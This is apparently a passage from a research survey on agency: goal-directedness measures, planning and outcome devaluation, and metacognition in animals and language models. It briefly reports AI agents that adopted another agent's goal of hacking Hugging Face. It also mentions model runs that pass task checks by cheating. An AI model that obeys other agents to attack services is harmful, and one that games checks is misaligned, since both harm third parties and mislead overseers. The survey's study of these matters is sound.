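A third kind of walker would also pass this test. It follows a fixed rule for each direction, such as "if the target is north, give the command for north". To distinguish it from a walker that chooses commands for their effects, the observer has to change what the commands do.

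### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. They object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so may count something as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet their definition, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

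Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, on ice. It moves the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way with 0.25. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with a probability of 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times in four. Choosing left then gives 0.70. A mouse that has had enough trials to discover the change, and that wants the cheese, should begin to choose left. The chance to discover it matters, because no system could adapt to a change it had no means of detecting.

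Applied to the three walkers, with all the controls reversed after the target has moved, the test gives these results.

| Walker | Target in the east | Target moved north | Controls reversed, target still north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased east | goes east | goes east | goes west |
| Fixed rule for each target position | goes east | goes north | goes south, away from the target |
| Adapts to the effects of its commands | goes east | goes north | goes south at first, then north |

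A thermostat alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would switch on the cooling when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They take the same view of programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the rewards it receives. The training process is an agent, but the finished program generally is not, because its policy no longer changes.

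*E. coli* would probably fail as well. If counterclockwise rotation of its flagella made it tumble, the cell would presumably still rotate them that way whenever food became more concentrated. A rat passes when it learns that two levers have swapped functions. A language-model agent has fixed weights, but it might pass within a single task. If someone tells it that two commands have swapped functions and it switches them accordingly, the adaptation lasts as long as the message stays in its context.

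The result of the test depends on which change the experimenter makes. A rat may learn that two levers have swapped but never learn that a lever works only on odd-numbered days. Failing one version of the test is therefore only weak evidence that a system has no goal. If the system passes several versions, that is strong evidence that the outcome affects its choices.

### A measure of degree

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to prediction but give a score instead of a verdict. They ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is pursuing a certain goal than by guessing at random. A utility function expresses the goal by giving each outcome a value. For each level of success, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. For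 a single choice among n actions, the score is

G = max over β of E[log π_β(action)] − log(1/n)

Here π_β is one of these policies, and β sets how strongly it favours better actions. At β = 0, the policy chooses at random. The measure's full name is maximum-entropy goal-directedness.

In one example, cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse. The mouse always sees where the cheese is, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of −0.50, using natural logarithms, while random guessing gives −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

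A mouse that always turns right scores zero when the cheese is on the left half the time, because the goal of reaching the cheese does not help to predict its turns. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 0.69. The measure can therefore distinguish a goal from a fixed bias only if the target moves.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the score reflects how closely its behaviour depends on the outcome, not which outcome it prefers. Harder goals can produce higher scores. In a simulated world with a cliff and wind, enlarging the goal region lowered the score of the best policies, because many other policies would also have done well. A system always scores zero for a goal that its actions cannot affect.

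MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If goals can concern the actions themselves, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because it can always have the goal of doing exactly what it does. They therefore think scoring a language model by its own text would not be very informative. The method is also limited because it compares behaviour with random guessing. A rolling ball would score very highly if someone treated its direction as a choice and a low position as its goal. Orseau and colleagues' device hypothesis guards against this better because it provides a non-random alternative.

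An observer has to choose the variables, the candidate goals and the conditions. Once two observers have agreed on these, it is a matter of fact whether the walker turns north when the target moves. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues, by contrast, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### Tests of language models

A language model may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal:

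GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is how well the model does on average, R₀ is how well random choices would do, and R_c is how well the model would do if it fully used its capabilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 14 cm, full use of its measured abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds 17 cm. Its score is then (17 − 14)/(18 − 14) = 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

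To estimate R_c, the study tested each ability separately and simulated how well the model would do if it performed equally well within the larger task. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8 cm block reduces that standard deviation from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm, so a model pursuing the goal should measure repeatedly. The four main tasks were to find and stack the two tallest blocks, to plan two towers of nearly equal height, to plan and build such towers, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. The study ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks.

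No model was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, although no block could be that big.

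The scores did not just measure success. When models had to build the towers they had planned, none performed perfectly, but the best two scored very highly because they built as well as they had when building was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the others in the larger task, so they scored lower. The models ranked similarly across the four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but didn't close the gap.

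The method assumes that a short subtask reveals a model's full ability. If a model doesn't use its full ability there either, R_c is too low and the score too high. Everitt and colleagues also tested only goals given in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to be brief, and measuring each block only once might serve that goal well. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

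*Just Do It!?* (2025) found what looks like the opposite problem in agents that operate a computer. On average, they showed "blind goal-directedness" in 80.8% of cases, pursuing a user's goal regardless of whether it was feasible or safe. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can keep pursuing a goal and still fail to use its ability to check whether the plan makes sense.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square in 300 grids, with ten attempts at each. The model saw the whole grid and moved one square at a time. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal in the smallest grids (7 by 7) and 78.7% in the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start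 and the goal, made no significant difference. A model with a fixed bias towards certain directions would have failed when the start and the goal were swapped.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the prompt does not always override this association.

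They also trained a second network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified around 70% of the squares and usually placed the model and its goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. The true share of such errors is probably smaller, since some random mistakes would also happen to be right in the reconstructed grid.

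A map that can be read from a model's internal activity does not necessarily guide its behaviour. When the researchers altered this activity, the model's moves changed only if they altered all the layers at once, so the map's causal role remains unclear. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also both reads internal activity and intervenes on it. It uses another language model to judge whether the resulting text agrees with the intended sub-goal.

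### Where goals come from

A designer, a user or another AI agent can set a system's goal from outside. A householder sets a thermostat's temperature, and a user asks a language-model agent to book a train. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, after another AI agent had supplied that goal. It is a separate question, about self-maintenance, whether such a goal is the system's own in the stricter sense that the system's continued existence depends on achieving it.

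Systems can also learn goals, and these may differ from what their trainers intended. Suppose someone trains a walker by rewarding it for reaching a target that is always to the east. It might learn to reach the target or just to go east, and either would give it a perfect record in training. The useless key may be a similar case, in which a tendency acquired in training competes with the goal in the prompt. But if a rat learns to press a lever for food and still wants only the food, it has learned a new way to reach an old goal rather than a new goal.

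A system sets its own goal when it generates or selects one that nobody specified. This is often a matter of degree, because the new goal may serve an older one. For example, an agent told to make a website faster may decide to shrink the images, a sub-goal the user didn't choose. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes a language-model agent with more freedom. It could propose its own tasks and solve them, but it tended to repeat itself, and its choices were sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

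*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how language models and people chose their own goals while learning. Most models were more inclined than people to pick easy goals and to pick the same goal again. Most also favoured the first goal available, which people did not. An experimenter could test that last tendency by shuffling the options. If a model always took the first option, whatever it was, it would be selecting a position on the list rather than a goal.

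## Planning: choosing actions by their predicted outcomes

A system can pursue a goal by repeating what has worked before or by predicting the outcome of each available action. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes planning as the capacity to formulate and carry out sequences of actions over time in efficient pursuit of goals. An observer often can't tell a planned action from a repeated one, because both methods usually lead to the same action. They lead to different actions when the value of an outcome suddenly changes.

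### Stored values and predicted outcomes

In habitual control, an animal or program stores a value for each action in each situation and performs the action with the highest value. It adjusts that value after each reward, as in the simple model of learned associations, but keeps no record of what the reward was. A rat under habitual control presses a lever because pressing has a high value, without representing the food that made the value high.

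Goal-directed control uses two separate records, one of what each action leads to and one of what each outcome is now worth. The system combines them at the moment of choice:

V(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o)

P(o|a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, U(o) is the current value of that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Dung notes that, in reinforcement learning, habitual control corresponds to certain model-free methods and goal-directed control to certain model-based ones. The "model" is an internal model of how actions change the surroundings.

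Suppose pressing a lever always gives a rat food worth 10, while grooming is worth 2. After long training, both methods give the lever a value of 10. An experimenter then makes the food worthless while the rat is away from the lever. The predicted value drops to 0 at once, because U(food) is now 0. The stored value stays at 10 until the rat presses again and gets the worthless food. If each press corrects a fifth of the error, the values change as follows.

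| | Lever, stored value | Lever, predicted value | Grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Food made worthless | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| After one more press | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| After eight more presses | 1.7 | 0 | 2 |

The habitual rat presses eight times for food it doesn't want, and the goal-directed rat not at all.

Predicting outcomes can take far more computation than acting from habit. With five possible actions at each step, there are almost ten million sequences of ten steps, whereas habitual control needs only one look-up per action. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* treats the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Habits are quick and usually good enough when the surroundings are stable.

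### Outcome devaluation in rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested which method rats use. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them a second type that did not depend on pressing. They then conditioned the experimental group to avoid the food the lever had produced, and the control group to avoid the other food. In the final test, both groups could press the lever, but no food came.

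Leaving out the food was essential, because if pressing had still produced it, even a purely habitual rat would have learned within a few presses that the lever now brought something nasty. Without food, the value a habitual rat has stored for pressing also falls, since pressing goes unrewarded, but it falls equally in both groups. The control group also rules out the possibility that a conditioned aversion makes rats less active in general. The experimental group pressed less than the control group, whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. The rats had evidently learned which food the lever produced, and used this knowledge together with their new dislike of that food.

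In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) varied the amount of training. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats that had earned it with 100 presses, but not in rats that had earned it with 500. The usual interpretation is that control passes from prediction to habit as an action becomes routine.

*Stimulus control of habits* reports a result that closely matches the stored values in the table. Rats that had learned an aversion to sucrose pellets ate fewer of them, but in a test without pellets they pressed for them as much as other rats did. They pressed less than the others only once presses produced pellets again and they experienced the result.

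The amount of training can't fully explain why animals become insensitive to devaluation. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) trained two groups of rats extensively, with similar amounts of two foods. One group earned one food by pressing a lever and received the other for free. The other group earned each food with a different lever, and only these rats remained sensitive to devaluation. Having to choose between actions with different results apparently keeps behavior dependent on those results. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reported that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 16 sessions but not after two or eight, so insensitivity need not come from long practice.

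### Do people form habits in the same way?

An experiment published in 2009 found that, after eating their fill of a snack, people who had practised pressing a key for it for three days kept pressing, while people who had practised for one day pressed less. Three later studies failed to replicate this difference. One of them, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reports five failed attempts.

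In two of these studies, most participants ignored devaluation even after one day of training, and the researchers concluded that the task produced habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, so they used money instead. After one or three days of training, one of two previously rewarding outcomes began to cost the participants money. Most of the 107 students adjusted their responses, and the amount of training made no difference. Habit-like pressing was more common where devaluation had been less effective and among those who had misunderstood the instructions. A reanalysis of the two earlier data sets also linked such pressing to ineffective devaluation.

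A devaluation test therefore provides stronger evidence when a system stops than when it continues. If the system stops without trying the action again, it has used information about the outcome. If it continues, it may be acting from habit, but it may also still want the outcome or not realise that anything has changed. Even a system that acts from habit may be able to predict outcomes. In other experiments, the same people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly and according to their goals when they had more time.

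### Instrumental value

The lever experiments involve a single step from action to outcome. On the philosopher Patrick Butlin's account, which Dung adopts, longer plans require sensitivity to instrumental value, which is the ability to treat an outcome as good because it makes something else possible later. For example, a robot with a low battery could treat getting a key as good only because the key opens the door to its charger.

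A model-free program can acquire this sensitivity. A common rule for doing so is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next situation. The rule uses the highest stored value of any action a′ available in s′. α is the learning rate, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

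Suppose a program must pick up a key and then open a door, which gives a reward of 10. Let α be 1 and γ be 0.9, with all values starting at 0. On the first successful run, the value of opening the door rises to 10, but the value of picking up the key stays at 0. On the second run, picking up the key leads to a situation where the best action has a value of 10, so the value of picking up the key becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9. From then on the program favors picking up the key, although that action never produces a reward directly.

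Butlin counts reinforcement learning systems as sensitive to instrumental value because they learn to maximise total reward over time, which may mean giving up a larger immediate reward. Dung accepts this as minimal planning. But the program with the key would fail a devaluation test, because it has learned that the key is worth having but has no record of what the key is for. If the reward behind the door disappeared, the program would need one more run to correct the value of the door and another to correct the value of the key. A system can therefore plan in this minimal sense while under purely habitual control.

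Butlin also requires that the system learn these relationships. Burying nuts in its first autumn helps a young squirrel through the winter, but the squirrel may be following an inherited routine that it would carry out even if somebody emptied every hole. Dung's reason for the requirement is that planning contributes to agency only if it comes with some flexibility.

A chess program with handwritten rules and a handwritten search method is a difficult case for the requirement that an agent learn what its actions lead to. The program has learned nothing, but it can find a queen sacrifice that wins five moves later in a position its programmer never imagined. If flexibility matters, it would be better to require that the system itself work out what its actions lead to, whether from experience or by calculation.

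Butlin also concludes that model-based systems act for reasons. They represent what their actions would lead to and how valuable the results would be, and they choose on that basis. In Butlin's view, this means they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Their representations of outcomes and value resemble the belief and the pro attitude in Davidson's account, and these representations cause the action through a calculation that connects them.

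Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control under another name, and that acting for a reason usually means something more demanding to philosophers. The brain also calculates the likely results of small muscle movements, through processes that people are not aware of and cannot reflect on. If calculating outcomes were enough, these movements would also count as done for reasons. Butlin acknowledges that philosophers often use a stricter notion. Under either notion, a devaluation test can show that a system acts on its predictions, but not that it has beliefs.

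### Breakfast for scrub jays

Scrub jays can remember what food they hid, where and how long ago, but this doesn't show that they hide it with a future meal in mind. Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, tested whether they do. Each bird woke up shut in one of two rooms, alternating each morning between one that always contained breakfast and one that never did. In the evenings, the birds ate powdered nuts, which they could not store. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole nuts and access to both rooms. The birds hid more nuts in the room without breakfast.

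The researchers measured only this first opportunity, so the birds could not have learned from earlier successes to store nuts there. But association could still explain the result. The birds had been hungry in one of the rooms, and if jays tend to hide food in places they associate with hunger, they would have stored nuts there without any thought of the next morning.

A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. Both rooms now offered breakfast, but one had peanuts and the other dog kibble. When the birds could store both foods, they put more of each in the room that usually lacked it. Hunger could not explain this, since they had eaten in both rooms. A defender of the associative view could still argue that jays tend to hide a food wherever they have seen little of it. This rule would help a bird that depends on scattered stores, and following it would require only a memory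 of where the bird had seen each food.

The foresight explanation and the revised associative explanation both fit the two experiments. A better test would vary where the bird will wake up while keeping its past experience of the rooms equal. For example, the birds could find both rooms empty equally often, with a coloured lamp each evening showing where they will wake up. A bird that predicts tomorrow's situation should use the lamp to choose between the rooms, whereas one that relies only on how scarce food has been in each room should treat them alike.

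### Does general competence require an internal model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can respond intelligently without storing a representation of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that limits what an agent can do without such a representation. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chances that action a in state s leads to state s′. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for other things, such as video generators and learned simulators.

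The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions to choose from, always sees the current state, and never chooses at random, and the transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent can take on any goal made up of at most n sub-goals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, it succeeds with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. From the agent's choices alone, it is then possible to calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

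|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.065 for n = 101 and about 0.0065 for n = 10,001. Agents that can reach more complex goals must therefore encode the world more accurately.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets over a door sill in three attempts out of four, and an experimenter wants to find this out without looking inside the robot or watching it at the sill. She gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways: beep, then get over the sill at most r times in 20 attempts, or flash, then get over it more than r times in 20 attempts. The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed, so it does best to pick the more likely alternative, and its first action shows which one it picked.

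If r is 14, the second alternative has a probability of about 62%, so a perfect robot flashes. If r is 15, the first has a probability of about 59%, so it beeps. The experimenter sees the robot switch at 15 and estimates the probability as 15/20, or 0.75. An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, but this matters less as the number of attempts grows.

Agents with only immediate goals need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot recover anything about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals one step ahead. An agent trying to get over a sill on its next move needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that is.

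A version of the method was also tested on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. The second extension applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the real states. The agent can reach a goal without noticing, but it still has to know the odds to choose the right bet. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes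 also shows that because the agent has unlimited time, it can do as well as possible after its first choice by moving at random, but notes that the result might fail if speed counted.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. Model-free training could still produce one, but the agent would end up with a model encoded in its policy. The researchers state that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model to plan. For example, an agent could look up the right action in an enormous table that covers every goal and every history. It would predict nothing, but an experimenter could still extract the transition probabilities from it by offering the same bets. It would even pass a devaluation test if the table had separate entries for hungry rats and for rats that dislike the food.

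Such a table would be absurdly large, which is some reason to expect real general agents to calculate instead, though this is not part of the proof. The theorem also gives little information about narrower systems. A thermostat has one kind of goal and needs no model of the room, and nobody has shown that a rat performs close to the optimum over the required range of goals. Even a very capable agent may lack accurate knowledge of rare events, because the bound allows large relative errors when P is small.

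### The length of a task and the depth of a plan

A widely used measure of AI agents seems at first to show how far ahead they can plan. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

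P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The estimates depend on the tasks and the scoring. When METR re-estimated 14 models with a new set of tasks in January 2026, the estimates changed somewhat, though mostly within the earlier margins of error. A model's estimate is also higher if runs that pass a task's checks by cheating are counted as successes rather than failures.

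Even a perfectly reliable time horizon would not measure the depth of a plan, which is the number of steps ahead a system must look to choose the right action now. Copying 600 addresses into a form might take a person five hours, but no entry depends on any other, so the depth is one. A chess problem may take two minutes and require looking nine moves ahead. Many long programming tasks lie in between, because the agent can write something, run it, read the error message and try again. The agent is then using feedback in place of prediction, which works well as long as mistakes are easy to undo.

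An experimenter could measure planning depth directly by giving an agent a map of rooms joined by one-way doors, where one of the first doors leads to a dead end k rooms later. She would increase k until the agent chose no better than chance. She would also have to decide whether to let the agent write out its reasoning first, since a model can explore a route in text before taking a step.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what this OpenAI model can do without writing out its reasoning. Its rough estimate is a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, although the model was close to the top of the scale. The estimate isn't comparable with METR's figures because the tasks and conditions differ, but both measure tasks by how long they take humans. The tasks include "n-hop look-up", in which each answer is needed to find the next, and the number of hops is closer to a measure of depth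 than minutes are.

Chai and Railton think it is still unclear how close agents based on language models can get to genuine logical or counterfactual reasoning. There is more direct evidence that such agents build models of unfamiliar surroundings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played a set of unfamiliar games and wrote down the rules of each in a logical shorthand of its own. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which would be hard to achieve by trial and error alone. To check whether the written rules guided its moves, an experimenter could change one rule in the notes without changing the game. If the agent relied on its notes, its next move should be right under the altered rule.

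## Reflection: monitoring and revising one's own states, goals and reasons

Reflection means monitoring, assessing and revising one's own states, goals or reasons. An agent that writes down the rules of an unfamiliar game has a model of the game but may have no model of itself. Reflection covers several abilities, and evidence that an agent has one of them may not be evidence that it has the others.

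### Four abilities

Suppose an accountant is checking an invoice late on a Friday. She registers her own uncertainty when she has a feeling that her total is wrong, and she adjusts her reasoning when she adds the column again from the bottom up. She notices how much she wants to sign and go home, and evaluates that desire when she wishes it were weaker. When she then asks whether wanting to go home is any reason to sign the invoice, and decides that it isn't, she is treating a consideration as something she can endorse or reject as a reason.

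Registering uncertainty requires an internal state that varies with how likely one's own judgement is to be right and can guide a further choice. It doesn't require changing how one reaches the judgement. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have been uncertain when it noted that it should measure its blocks again, but it did not measure them again.

Adjusting one's reasoning also requires some control over it. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman assigns this control to a separate layer of a mind's architecture. In his scheme, a reactive layer links conditions directly to responses, as a thermostat does. A deliberative layer represents possible actions and compares them before the system acts. A meta-management layer monitors, evaluates and partly controls what happens inside the system, including its deliberation. A chess program with only the first two layers might spend all its time on one line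 of play. With a meta-management layer, it could detect that the search was producing nothing new and switch to another move. A timer that cut off every search after two minutes would sometimes have the same effect, but it wouldn't track whether the search was making progress.

Evaluating a desire requires an attitude towards something one wants, and a program that manages its own search may lack such an attitude. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some desire. He describes a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, but has no wish for the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire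 to move one to act. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain. A "wanton" may be very good at working out how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt counts all nonhuman animals with desires, and all very young children, as wantons.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the craving it opposes. For example, an addict might want to be rid of his craving only because he fears his neighbours' gossip.

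The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To do this, a person needs an attitude towards the desire and the idea that a consideration can count in favour of an action, and her answer must be able to change what she does. Davidson's account requires less, since a man can take the stairs for the exercise without ever asking whether exercise is worth the trouble. Dung follows Korsgaard in suggesting that acting for reasons may require representing them as reasons and approving or rejecting them. He includes these abilities in his "intentionality" dimension, but leaves open whether a system could have reasons of its own without them.

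### Monkeys that decline a memory test

Monkeys cannot tell an experimenter that they have forgotten something, but they can decline a test they would probably fail. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, gave two monkeys this option. A monkey saw a picture on a screen and, after a delay, could earn a favourite food by picking it out from several others. On two-thirds of the trials, before seeing these choices, the monkey could decline the test and receive a less attractive food. On the other third, it had to take the test.

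The forced tests show how well the monkey remembers on average. Suppose it remembers the picture on 60% of trials, guesses on the rest, and has four pictures to choose from. Its accuracy on forced tests is then

0.6 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.7

Suppose a monkey is right on 70% of the memory tests it is forced to take. If it declined optional tests at random, it would also be right on 70% of the ones it took. If it declined exactly when it had forgotten, it would be right on all of the ones it took. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on forced ones, so their choices must have depended on something connected with their memory.

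*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, reports that Hampton's monkeys declined tests after long delays and that their accuracy generally fell as the delay grew. When they could choose whether to take a test, however, they remained accurate even after long delays. A monkey could do fairly well by declining after every long delay, since it is more likely to have forgotten by then. But a rule based only on waiting time could not make it more accurate on chosen tests than on forced tests with the same delay.

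Alternatively, long training on one type of test may teach a monkey which trials to decline. Templer and Hampton (2011) addressed this criticism in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* by checking whether the behaviour carried over to other tests. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that in such tests monkeys tended to decline after longer intervals or when they had seen no picture to remember.

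Monkeys can also bet on an answer they have already given. The fox study describes an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which monkeys saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. After answering, they chose between two icons. One gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the other always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

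*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018) reports an experiment in which monkeys saw five images one after another and had to choose which of two had come first. They were less accurate when the two had appeared close together in the sequence, and they avoided these tests more often. The test did not show how close together the images had appeared.

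### First-order explanations

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, writing with David Williams in 2019, objected that such choices may reflect first-order estimates of risk or effort, which are about the task rather than the animal's own mental states. If a monkey's memory of the picture is weak, taking the test may seem like a bad gamble. The monkey can then decline without having a second-order state, such as a representation that its memory is weak.

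Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, argues that some of the monkeys' choices depend on "private" signals, which an outside observer could not detect. This counts against the idea that the monkeys respond only to visible features of the test. But a private signal can still be first-order. Hunger is private too, and a rat can eat when it is hungry without reflecting on its hunger.

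Hampton also cites an experiment in which a simultaneous second task interfered more with monkeys' judgements of their own uncertainty than with the judgements they were uncertain about. This suggests that the two kinds of judgement depend on partly separate processes. However, Carruthers and Williams could accept this result, because working out whether a gamble is worthwhile may also take mental effort. In another experiment, monkeys were more confident about high-contrast images than about low-contrast ones, though no more accurate. Their confidence and their answers evidently depend on different information. People's confidence also depends on indirect cues, so this doesn't show that monkeys lack metacognition (the monitoring and control of one's own thinking).

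These experiments are good evidence that something in a rhesus monkey varies with the reliability of its memory and guides its choices. That meets the definition of registering uncertainty given above. The experiments don't show that the monkey represents its memory as a memory, and anyone who requires this can reasonably remain unconvinced. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that progress in this debate ultimately required neural as well as behavioural evidence.

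Metacognitive ability may not increase with a species' general intelligence or closeness to humans. Hampton describes the evidence as comparatively strong for rats but relatively weak for pigeons and dogs. Capuchin monkeys behave metacognitively much less often than rhesus monkeys in the same situations. He warns that some of these differences may come from unequal research effort or from tests that are poorly suited to some species.

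### A proposed design for reflective machines

In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Sarkadi (2023) sketch, but have not built, an architecture for artificial agents that would monitor and revise themselves. They start from the textbook learning agent, in which a "critic" judges the agent's performance and a learning component improves it. They then add a reflective layer containing models of the agent itself, of others and of the wider context, including social norms. They distinguish four tiers, which one can illustrate with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner.

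| Tier | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | predicts the results of a proposed action and can block it | cancels a run that would wake the household |
| 2 | learns and updates its reflective models from experience | learns that a worn brush makes it slow on carpet |
| 3 | proposes several ways forward and tests them internally | compares cleaning only the hall now with cleaning the whole floor later |
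| 4 | represents what it has learned in new ways | replaces a list of places where it got stuck with the concept "loose rug" |

Separating reflection from ordinary decision-making has a practical advantage. If the household changes its quiet hours, the robot only has to check its plans against the new hours and can keep using everything it has learned about cleaning.

The design would let an agent adjust its own reasoning. In one processing loop, the agent would ask whether it is stuck, and in another, whether it could learn differently. The design also comes close to evaluating desires, because the agent could ask whether a different reward function would better serve its high-level goals. But it falls short of Korsgaard's kind of reflection, because people supply those high-level goals and the design doesn't explain how the agent could decide that one of them was not worth pursuing.

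Lewis and Sarkadi wrote in 2023 that mainstream AI lacked reflection entirely. This is now doubtful for adjusting one's reasoning, since a language model can write out a solution, find a mistake in it and correct it. However, the model can do this by reading its own text as it would read anyone else's, without monitoring its internal states.

### Injecting "thoughts" into language models

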